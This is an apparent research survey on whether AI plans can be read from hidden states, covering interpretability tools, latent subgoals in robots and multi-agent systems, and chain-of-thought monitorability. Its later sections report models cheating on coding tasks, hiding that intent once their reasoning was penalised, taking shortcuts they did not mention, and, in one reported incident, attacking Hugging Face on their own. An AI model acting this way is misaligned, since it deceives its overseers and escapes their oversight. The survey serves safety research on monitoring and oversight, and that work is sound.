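In these tests, deleting the most active features did no more damage than deleting random ones, except on Sudoku when only 16 features were deleted (a loss of 3.1 points, against 2.1 for random features). Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the state and doesn't depend on a small set of important features. Training with the full gradient gave the same result, so the original training shortcut doesn't seem to be the cause.

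Error from the autoencoder is another possible explanation, because it affects both columns. After deleting features, the researchers ran the model on a state that the autoencoder had rebuilt, and they compared the result with the untouched model. An imperfect rebuild would do the same damage whichever features they deleted, which would explain why the losses in the last row are almost identical, at 29.64 and 29.63 points.

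In an autoencoder that Rodrigues and Kang examined for Sudoku, 1,799 of the 2,048 features were never active or active less than 0.1% of the time. Deleting fifty features drawn at random from the full dictionary would therefore remove very little. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a state that the autoencoder rebuilds with nothing deleted. Rodrigues and Kang point out that activity may be the wrong way to rank features, since a highly active feature needn't have much effect on the answer.

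### Words chosen in advance

In ordinary language models, it is clearer what to look for, because a plan for a rhyme may be a single word, like the "rabbit" that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nainani and colleagues turned that kind of experiment into a procedure that can search for plans in other texts.

A feature is a candidate for part of a plan if projecting its direction through the model's output layer ranks a later word among the most likely tokens. It counts as part of the plan only if it also passes the suppression test described earlier.

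Testing every feature separately would take about 42 million trials for a 100-token text in Gemma-2-2B. Nainani and colleagues therefore keep only a set of features that reproduces most of the next prediction, then group the features that point to the same later word and suppress each group together.

The researchers applied the procedure to 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They found planning in some places and improvisation in others, sometimes at successive tokens of the same program. In one problem, the task was to sort pairs by their second element. After "sorted(marks", the model wrote a comma, and eight tokens later it wrote the "1" that selects the second element. Features active before the comma already favoured that "1". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

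The version of Gemma without instruction training still solved the problems where the main version improvised, but did worse on those that involved planning. Nainani and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction training improves planning that already exists.

The procedure can miss plans. It excludes later words that already appear in the prompt, because a feature for such a word may only reflect what the model has read. It also can't detect a plan that doesn't correspond to one word, such as "give the objection first, then answer it". Using a different method, patching, Ma and Rui also found a strong effect in only one of the models they tested. Planning a word in advance is therefore real but far from universal, and these experiments provide little evidence about plans for whole paragraphs or tasks.

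### Results inside continuous thoughts

Models that reason in continuous thoughts produce a series of hidden states in place of written steps, so researchers know which states to decode. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* decodes them through the output layer. One problem asks how long Carmen takes to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Coconut's thoughts decoded to 30, then 40, then 70, which are the expected intermediate results and the answer.

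To check this at scale, the paper took the ten most likely tokens for each thought and searched them for a complete correct solution. It studied Coconut and CODI, each built on two base models. Depending on the model, the search found an expected solution in 65% to 93% of cases when the answer was correct and 24% to 36% when it was wrong. It found solutions taken from other problems in only 2% to 8% of cases, so it did not match just any solution.

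The search behind these figures could use numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the figures for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because the models' thoughts usually contain the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them. The thoughts also rarely decode to operations such as plus or times. Most of what researchers can read is therefore a record of calculations already made, whereas a plan would have to contain something about the next operation.

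A second experiment changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded values changed to match. For example, if Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, the decoded 30 should become 40. The paper tried three such changes for each step. For the smaller Coconut model, it confirmed a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers when at least one change per step had to work, and for 67% when all three had to. The rates for the larger Coconut model were up to 49 percentage points lower.

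This shows that the decoded numbers follow the calculation, but the paper doesn't claim that the model uses them. The experiment changes the question rather than the thought, so the model could reach its new answer without them. Aswal and colleagues provide better evidence of use by swapping whole thoughts between arithmetic problems.

### Putting hidden states into words

Probes can find only the facts researchers train them to detect, and features need interpretation. Some newer tools try to describe a hidden state in ordinary sentences. If such a description includes a plan, researchers can test it directly by editing the plan, turning the edited text back into a hidden state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

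*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that can be used to read plans out of hidden states. It uses two modified copies of the language model. The verbaliser receives a hidden state and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Training rewards a close match between the original and the reproduction. For three Claude models, the reproductions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

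Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about the man who had to grab a carrot. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both descriptions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting states, **Δ**, is the direction of the edit. They added it to the model's own state **h** at the line break:

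**h** → **h** + α ‖**h**‖ **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖,

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time. Some lines came out oddly, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a "mouse" direction might make the word more likely whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt implied that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a hidden state from the system prompt. This made odd numbers much more common, and more common than a change in a random direction did. The edited text didn't name a number, so the model must have used the altered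 information to choose one.

Both edits pass the test at least partly, but they are stronger evidence that the reconstructor works than that the verbaliser does. The reconstructor has learned how hidden states represent "mouse" or "penalty", so an edit could work even if the original description was a lucky guess. A useful control would be to make the rabbit-to-mouse edit in a description of a state from an unrelated text, then add the resulting direction at the line break. If this changed the rhyme just as often, the success of the original edit would be weak evidence that the verbaliser had read a plan.

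This concern matters in practice because the descriptions contain many false statements. The ones for the carrot poem, for example, mention lines that weren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

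*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines the problem by flipping single claims in descriptions from a publicly released tool of this kind. It argues that a description can reconstruct a state well because its gist is right, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that every claim in the description is true. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) finds that an edit may closely match a hidden state without reproducing the behaviour that goes with it. Training the edit to match the model's output probabilities worked better.

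A harder test is whether reading hidden states helps predict a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary prompts and measured which changes to the prompt removed them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 of 30.

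They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether such changes would matter. It saw the conversation, and in some versions could also consult sparse autoencoder features, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about hidden states. None of the tools improved its predictions. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included the causal link between the two in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed. Although many of these behaviours don't involve a plan, and the predictor could only read the states, not edit them, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict a model's behaviour from a description of its hidden states.

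Better reconstruction may not solve the problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several of these autoencoders for Qwen3-8B. In one test, Qwen had to answer competition mathematics problems without writing out any steps, and a judge checked whether the description of its last state before the answer named a plausible method. This is close to testing whether the description reveals the model's plan. Scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the method may matter less for rebuilding the state than other details do, so with longer training the descriptions drop it in favor of those details.

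Rewarding true statements near the end of training made the descriptions much more accurate, but also made them less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had inserted into the hidden states. In another test, the decoder had to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor any of the improvements raised its score on this test after the first 100 rounds. The hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, in which case a better decoder wouldn't help.

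## Text subgoals against hidden subgoals in agents

In many agents, a planner network sets subgoals and an executor network carries them out. The Lisbon agent's planner could send its executor the words "find a flight that lands by Monday evening" or a vector of 512 numbers.

To measure what the vector adds, researchers would have to keep the planner, executor, training data and computation the same, and change only what passes between the two networks. They would also have to train each version with its own interface, because an executor trained only with vectors can't be expected to follow words. Few studies come close. Most compare a new system that uses hidden subgoals with an older one that uses words, so other differences between the systems could explain the gain.

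### Learned codes for robot arms

*From LLMs to Actions* (2024) introduced a method called Latent Codes as Bridges. The method connects LLaVA, a language model that can also read images, to a smaller network that moves a simulated robot arm. LLaVA learns to write a special token whenever a request calls for action, and its last hidden state at that token becomes the smaller network's goal. The paper argues that some movements, such as a dance, are hard to describe in words.

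One test used CALVIN, a simulated desk where a robot receives five instructions in a row. The new system completed 1.78 of them on average, compared with 1.42 for the same executor without LLaVA. But GPT-4 had reworded the instructions, and the executor's own small text encoder handles unfamiliar wording poorly, so LLaVA may have helped only by understanding the new wording. The test did not include a version in which LLaVA translated each instruction into familiar words and passed that text to the executor.

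A second test, with coloured blocks on a table, did include such a version, in which the researchers trained LLaVA to write the exact commands the executor knew. In one task, the robot had to find the block nearest a corner and push it to another block of the same colour. LLaVA's written commands worked about as well as giving the executor the correct command, and the learned code did as well or better. However, the researchers trained the planner and executor together only in the learned-code version, so the interface wasn't the only difference.

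The code also depends on language, because part of the training loss pulls it towards an embedding of the written command. The researchers found this part of the loss necessary.

### Vectors and written subtasks in newer robots

In 2025 the robotics company Figure announced *Helix*, which controls the upper body of a humanoid robot. A slow module with 7 billion parameters reads the camera image and a spoken or typed command, and produces one vector 7 to 9 times a second. A fast module with 80 million parameters reads the latest vector and chooses movements 200 times a second, so each vector covers roughly 22 to 29 movements. The gradient passes from the fast module back into the slow one, so training can shape the vector to suit the fast module.

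Figure trained the system on about 500 hours of demonstrations by human operators. It reports that the robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar household objects and that two robots put away groceries together. It gives no success rates and doesn't compare the vectors with written subtasks. Each vector lasts only about an eighth of a second, so it may describe little more than the current movement. People supplied the larger steps in words, such as "Hand the bag of cookies to the robot on your right".

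Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, uses written subtasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes two of the company's systems. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a vision-language model breaks a request into short steps and passes them to a separate executor. The other system, π0.5, does both jobs in one network. It writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate", then produces a series of actions, and it updates the subtask less often than the actions. Figure and Physical Intelligence use different robots, data and tasks, so we can't tell from their results which interface is better.

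Pairing a slow planner with a fast executor can help whether they are connected by text or by hidden features. The survey also describes HiRT, in which a slow model guides a fast executor through hidden features. This design doubled how often the robot could adjust its movements. Success on tasks with moving objects rose from 48% to 75%, while success on static tasks stayed about the same. Faster reactions would explain that pattern, and an executor could react just as fast if it kept following a written subtask between updates.

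### Two closer comparisons

In *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026), a single executor could receive either a hidden plan or a language command. A robot had to pick one of two cubes. The hidden plan steered its choice in all three training runs, with effects of +0.70, +0.48 and +0.45. In one of the language versions, a frozen language model chose the cube, and the robot could perform the task but largely ignored the command. A single word can convey a choice between two cubes, which is only one bit, so the failure suggests a problem with how that version handled the command and is little evidence about how much words can convey.

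*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) tested a system in which a chess engine analysed a position and passed its analysis to a language model with 14 billion parameters. It changed only the interface between the two and retrained the system each time. The language model scored 52.7 on a move-imitation task when it received only 32 hidden vectors and 53.3 when it also received text, a difference within the margin of error.

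The researchers also swapped some of the vectors for ones from other positions. The more they swapped, the closer the scores fell to those of a text-only version, so the vectors' content mattered. But the text mainly listed the engine's preferred moves. The experiment therefore shows that hidden states can convey more than a short summary, but not how a fuller written analysis would have done. It also tested advice from a specialist rather than subgoals for an executor.

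### Subgoals without labels

Another possible advantage of hidden subgoals is that nobody has to name them. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some agents moved through a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The data didn't include any goals, but in the grid world a probe could decode the current subgoal from the network's hidden states.

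The researchers then froze this network and added a second one, called a metacontroller. At each step, the metacontroller proposes a new code, *z̃*ₜ, and a gate, *β*ₜ, determines how much of it to use:

*z*ₜ = *β*ₜ *z̃*ₜ + (1 − *β*ₜ) *z*ₜ₋₁.

The old code stays in use when *β* is 0, and the new code replaces it when *β* is 1. A decoder turns the code into a matrix *U*, which changes the frozen network's hidden state from *e* to *e* + *Ue* about halfway through its layers.

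During training, the metacontroller receives the whole sequence, including future steps, and learns codes that help predict the expert's actions. A KL penalty, like the one for plan variables, limits how much information the codes can carry. The gate learned to stay near 0 and jump close to 1 when the expert moved on to its next subgoal, although those moments were not labeled. This worked only when the first network was frozen. When the researchers trained both networks together, the gate usually switched only once, at the start.

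The final test used longer sequences of subgoals in new orders, with a reward only for completing the whole sequence. An agent that sampled one action at a time succeeded about once in a million attempts, so standard reinforcement learning on single actions had almost no successes to learn from and failed. Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained a policy to choose codes, each of which stayed in force until the gate switched, and it reached a high success rate. A version that chose a new code at every step started out better than the single-action agent but failed to learn the task, which is good evidence that the codes need to persist.

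These codes come closer to real plans than most of the hidden states described so far, because they last for many steps and changing them changes what the agent does. But the study did not test written subgoals. The researchers had earlier used labels to train one controller for each subgoal, and switching these on in the right order also solved the new tasks at a high rate. A written list such as "blue, then red" would have identified the right controllers. The hidden codes' clearest advantage here is that they need no labels. Kobayashi and colleagues also urge caution because the tasks were simple and built to have subgoals.

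### Hidden states passed between language models

Language-model agents that work together usually send each other text. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the text with hidden states in a system called LatentMAS. Each agent produces a series of continuous thoughts, much as Coconut does but without extra training. It then passes on its key-value cache, the stored numbers that attention uses to look back at earlier positions. The next agent places this cache before its own. Only the last agent writes an answer.

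The researchers tested LatentMAS with a chain of four agents (planner, critic, refiner and solver) and with a group of specialists whose work a final agent combined. Compared with text versions of the same arrangements, it produced 70.8% fewer output tokens in the chain and 83.7% fewer in the group, and ran about four times as fast in both.

The gain in accuracy is smaller than the paper's headline figures. Zou and colleagues report average gains over text of 2.8% for the chain and 4.6% for the group, but a simple average of the differences in their tables for the Qwen3 models gives about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. Some of the larger differences come from competition tests with only 30 problems, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

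LatentMAS also changes how each agent reasons, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface. The results below, for Qwen3-8B in the chain, separate the two changes. MBPP+ is a programming test, and MedQA uses medical exam questions.

| Reasoning | Messages | GSM8K | MBPP+ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Text | Hidden states | 90.1% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
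| Hidden | Text, last 128 tokens only | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| Hidden | Hidden states | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

Agents that reasoned in text were less accurate on all three tests when their messages were switched from text to hidden states. Agents that reasoned in hidden states did much better with hidden messages than with text, but the text version could pass on only its last 128 tokens. Neither comparison shows that hidden messages are better in general.

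### Do the receiving agents use the content?

In 2026, three groups examined LatentMAS or its method of passing messages. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) replaced the sender's cache with one from a different question. On standard tests, this changed the Qwen3 models' accuracy by at most about 1.5 points. With Qwen3-8B on MedQA, filling the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using the cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have benefited from a normal-looking cache, whatever question it came from.

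The cache's content mattered when the sender knew something the receiver didn't. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender invented pairs of names and code words, then asked the receiver about one of them. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache, and about 24% correctly with a cache of irrelevant pairs. It also answered every question correctly when given the pairs as text in its prompt. Cheng and colleagues don't treat this as a fair test of text messages, but it shows that text was enough for this task.

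Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found a larger role for content. With Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics, hidden messages raised accuracy by 15 points over no message. Messages from other problems produced 8.3 points of that gain, and the other 6.7 required the right message. This test used only 60 problems. On GSM8K, they found that the right content added 5.2 points for the same model, while it added 1.5 in Cheng and colleagues' much larger test.

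Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, came closest to changing only the interface. Their agents first answered each question alone. The researchers saved these answers and reused them in every condition, so that only the message and its delivery changed. The receiver could then revise its answer. The researchers adapted two hidden channels, one from LatentMAS and one from a system called StateBridge. The results below are for Qwen3-4B on MedQA.

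| Message | Wrong answers corrected when the sender was right | Right answers kept when the sender was wrong | Estimated overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 98.3% | 70.3% |
| Full text | 80.2% | 42.2% | 70.9% |
| StateBridge | 54.3% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| LatentMAS | 69.8% | 32.8% | 69.9% |

The channel strongly affected how often the receiver changed its answer, but its corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. The receiver's instructions mattered too. When Li and colleagues told it to check the sender's claims in a fixed order, the share of right answers it kept with LatentMAS messages rose from 32.8% to 78.4%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 69.8% to 44.0%.

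### What words make easier

Because words can be recombined, an executor that has learned "push the red ball" and "lift the blue cube" has some basis for following "push the blue cube", whereas it would have no basis for following an arbitrary code for that task. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) was an early test of this idea, in a simulated world of movable objects. It compared language with codes that came from the same supervision but lacked this structure. Agents that used language learned more varied skills and generalised better to new ones. This doesn't show that every kind of vector has the same weakness, since Kobayashi and colleagues' hidden codes also worked in new orders.

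People can also correct text subgoals in the middle of a task. The *Physical AI* survey describes RT-H, a robot system that puts short phrases such as "move arm forward" between the task and the action, and learns from human corrections. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested how far written reasoning controls a simulated robot. When the robot was given a wrong instruction, replacing its reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction repaired its behaviour. Putting wrong text into the reasoning corrupted the robot's behaviour.

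Not every correction will work, because robots learn from a narrow range of commands. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) describes robot-training language as much more repetitive than ordinary speech. For example, a robot trained on commands about single objects may need a planner to break down a request to put every yellow object in one bin and every blue one in another into several single-object commands.

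Finally, any model that reads the language can use text without an adapter. LatentMAS assumes that all its agents have transformer layers of the same shape, and Zou and colleagues suggest a trained adapter for other cases. Cache-to-Cache, which links different models, needs a trained component to combine their caches, as *Beyond tokens* notes. Cheng and colleagues tested a released version that links Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. On the questions about invented pairs, the receiving model got 114 to 117 of 500 right with the correct cache and 104 to 126 with the wrong one. With the pairs written in its prompt, it got at least 498 right. Other versions of Cache-to-Cache might do better.

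### Systems that keep both channels

Some systems produce text alongside a hidden plan. In Latent Codes as Bridges, LLaVA can write "I will move the blue cube on the bottom right to the blue moon" before the action token, but the executor receives only the token's vector. The sentence may describe that vector accurately, but the design does not guarantee this.

LatentMAS has a debug mode in which each agent also writes a text response from the same context as its hidden thoughts. Zou and colleagues checked 100 of these texts. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong. This makes the text useful for finding errors. But on an easy question, the text and the hidden thoughts would both tend to be good even if they took different approaches, so the agreement doesn't show that the text reveals the hidden plan.

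*Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) trains a robot's planner to reason in compact hidden states that it can also put into words. The executor reads the planner's cache rather than those words, so here too the words may not match the plan the executor follows. MolmoAct, described in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), makes its plan readable without words. Before choosing actions, it draws the path the robot should follow, and a person can edit that path.

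When a written subgoal is the planner's only message to the executor, as in Hi Robot's design, anyone who reads it sees everything the planner sent, even if the executor misunderstands it. Text doesn't give that guarantee in a system where the planner also sends a hidden vector. Researchers could check which one the executor follows by making them disagree, for example by pairing the words "blue cube" with the vector for the red one. If the robot reaches for the red cube, it is following the vector, and correcting the text won't change what it does.

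## What oversight loses when plans are not text

A person can steer an agent through its plan only if the plan is in a form that person can use. Suppose the Lisbon agent writes "book the hotel first, then find a flight with the remaining money". Before the agent spends anything, the traveller can read this and veto it, or edit it to put the flight first. While the agent works, the traveller can compare its clicks with the plan. If the trip goes wrong, an auditor can read the plan a year later to find out what the agent was trying to do.

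Hidden plans still allow some of these uses. The table compares a written subgoal with a learned symbol, a vector that a decoder can turn into a sentence, and the state of a slow module.

| Use | Written subgoal | Learned symbol | Decodable vector | Module state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read before the action | yes | only the kind of step | roughly | only what a probe looks for |
| Veto | yes | by kind of step | if the decoded sentence is right | mostly blind |
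| Edit | change the words | swap the symbol | change the sentence and encode it again | replace all or part of the state |
| Compare with the action | yes | only the kind of step | with decoding errors | only what a probe looks for |
| Audit afterwards | from the text alone | with a key to the symbols | with the decoder | with the model and its probes |

Someone with a key to the learned symbols could stop a hotel search before it starts. But further training can change how the model uses a symbol, so the key may go out of date.

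A decodable vector keeps all five uses only in principle, because the decoded sentence may leave out something that affects the next step. Sentence vectors are most fragile when they encode numbers and identifiers, which matter most just before a payment. Edits are also unreliable. Changing the rabbit to a mouse in the description of Claude's hidden state changed the rhyme only about half the time.

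Oversight loses the most when the plan is a module's internal state. Replacing the slow module's state in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model with one from another Sudoku makes the model output something close to that puzzle's solution. This swap can override the model, but it isn't like changing one line of a written plan.

Anyone can read an old line of text, but to read a logged vector, an auditor would need the right version of the model and a decoder that works for it. Storing the vectors would be easy. A vector of 512 numbers at two bytes each takes up about a kilobyte, so a log of thirty clicks, with one vector per click, would take up about 30 kilobytes.

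### The dispute over Astra

Until recently, most models with hidden reasoning were small or experimental. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for the looped transformer, in Astra, its next leading model. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't reliably read.

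Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He didn't deny the use of recurrence, but wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) adds that OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. He also expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

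Even if the report is right, Astra isn't a two-level planner, because looping repeats the same layers and nothing in that design makes one part of the network set goals for another. Astra also still writes a chain of thought in text and reads it back. The dispute is about how much reasoning the model can do between one written token and the next.

Even so, some safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models, acting on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened.

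Several of the experts Kahn describes were worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. They feared that if one leading company loops its layers a little, others may copy it and go further, until nobody can read the reasoning. The position paper by Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote that paper.

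Others see less reason for alarm. Hashim calls the reported change a very small but potentially significant step, and notes that a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth would still have to write down much of its reasoning. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) treats the architecture as a rumour and questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought.

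A rough calculation shows why both reactions make sense. Suppose one pass through a model can carry out six dependent steps. A calculation of 600 steps then takes at least 100 passes, with written tokens between them. Doubling the depth reduces this to 50, which still leaves plenty of text to read. But a plan that takes ten steps to form now fits into one pass instead of two. Doubling the depth therefore does little to hide long reasoning, but it could hide more short plans.

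Depth alone also doesn't determine what a chain of thought reveals. OpenAI's system card for Astra reported that the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. This supports the critics' concern, but Astra differs from those models in many ways, so the comparison can't establish that looping caused the drop.

### Two indirect measures

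OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) looks at causes more directly. It uses two proxies that are easier to measure than monitorability itself: how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, and how well it can shape its written reasoning on request, called controllability.

The proxies roughly match the two reasons to expect useful text, necessity and propensity. A model that can solve a problem without writing has less need to write, and one that can shape its reasoning could, if it had a motive, hide the important part from a monitor.

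The study found that models perform better without written reasoning when the base model, which is the model before any training to follow instructions or reason, has lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture, but not all, also improve this performance. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can both increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

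Controllability started low. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks that paired ordinary test questions with instructions about the reasoning. Some instructions were to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. The models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

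Larger models had more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. Telling models they were being monitored raised it slightly. In a small open model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut controllability by more than a factor of ten, whereas the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase it. The effect may therefore depend on what the training rewards, and a low score for one generation of models is weak evidence that the next will also score low.

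It may not hold across developers either. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody noticed this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

Both proxies can mislead. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, so good performance without text doesn't prove that a monitor will miss anything. Low controllability doesn't prove that a monitor will catch everything, because a model that can't avoid capital letters through a thousand words of reasoning may still be able to leave out one sentence about exceeding the budget. The controllability tests also measure whether a model obeys a user's request, and OpenAI acknowledges that the ideal test would use models that pursue bad aims of their own.

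### Better prediction may mean less need to write

In a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover collects evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity reliably do more work without written reasoning. Looping and other changes to the architecture can add to the effect.

The ages problem suggests a possible mechanism. If a web page gives the three facts about Chenny, Alyana and Anne and then states that Anne is 8 without showing the working, a model has to subtract 4 and add 2 inside its layers to predict the "8". Text often gives results without the working, so training for better prediction rewards hidden calculation, even in an ordinary transformer.

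The correlation doesn't prove this, because base models with lower perplexity are usually larger and often deeper, and depth alone could help them calculate silently. More silent calculation also isn't the same as more hidden planning.

If the argument is right, it supports Pachocki's claim that monitoring will get harder whatever the architecture. Developers can't simply avoid lower perplexity, because it is a basic aim of pretraining. But this is a weak defence of looping, which would add a second cause of the same problem and make it arrive sooner.

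### Text is no guarantee

Written plans can also stop being informative while remaining readable. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported an early example, in which a monitor that read models' reasoning could catch them cheating on coding tasks. When researchers penalised the "bad thoughts" it found, most of the cheating continued, but the models' reasoning no longer showed their intent to cheat.

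Google later measured the same kind of change after a mistake in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. Google didn't use the run for any production model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

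In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than long training in general, caused the change. Even after the penalty, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor reading the text could have found evidence of most of them.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that even when the reward leaves out the reasoning, penalising bad outputs can make the reasoning look safer than it is. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may apply the same style to its reasoning. Harmless-looking reasoning may also make a harmless-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper introduces two ways to reduce these effects.

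Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses how OpenAI accidentally exposed the chain of thought to automatic graders while training recent models. It notes that Anthropic made the same mistake with several Claude models. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitorability, and the review mostly agrees with its analysis. Some exposure to graders may therefore do little harm, or less than current tests can detect.

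Developers may also be able to restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models tested, each of which had degraded reasoning. One had learned to compress its chain of thought, another had learned to evade a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents that made it harder to monitor. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. But a private code could in principle also carry information about the output, so the reward alone doesn't ensure that people can read the chain of thought.

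These cases weaken the claim that text shows what a model is planning, but text is still easier to check than vectors. Google could count unmentioned shortcuts because the model normally mentioned most of them. With a hidden plan, researchers would first have to build a tool to decode it and show that the tool worked before they could notice that shortcuts appeared in the plan less often.

### Watching actions and reading activations

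An overseer who can't read an agent's plan can still watch what the agent does. This works well if each action is easy to judge and reverse. A rule that holds every payment over 900 euros would stop the Lisbon agent from buying an expensive flight, whatever its plan was.

Monitoring only actions and outputs works less well when harmless steps add up to a harmful result. Booking a hotel for 500 euros looks fine until every remaining flight turns out to cost at least 450, which puts the trip over budget. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, if agents reasoned in vectors, overseers could judge the agents' behaviour but could not see their goals, beliefs or plans.

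Reading activations, the numbers inside the network, is meant to fill that gap. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that already uses activation probes as its first layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and further layers. Probes suit the first layer because they can scan for known warning signs without depending on what the model writes. They are less suited to explaining an unfamiliar plan, and the tools that describe hidden states in sentences still get many details wrong.

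For now, these methods work better alongside written reasoning than in place of it, partly because an investigator has a specific place to look when a probe's output conflicts with a written plan.

### What developers could disclose or limit

A more modest proposal, from draganover, is for every leading developer to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can complete without written reasoning. OpenAI has already done this. In March, it also promised to include controllability alongside monitorability in the system cards for its future leading models.

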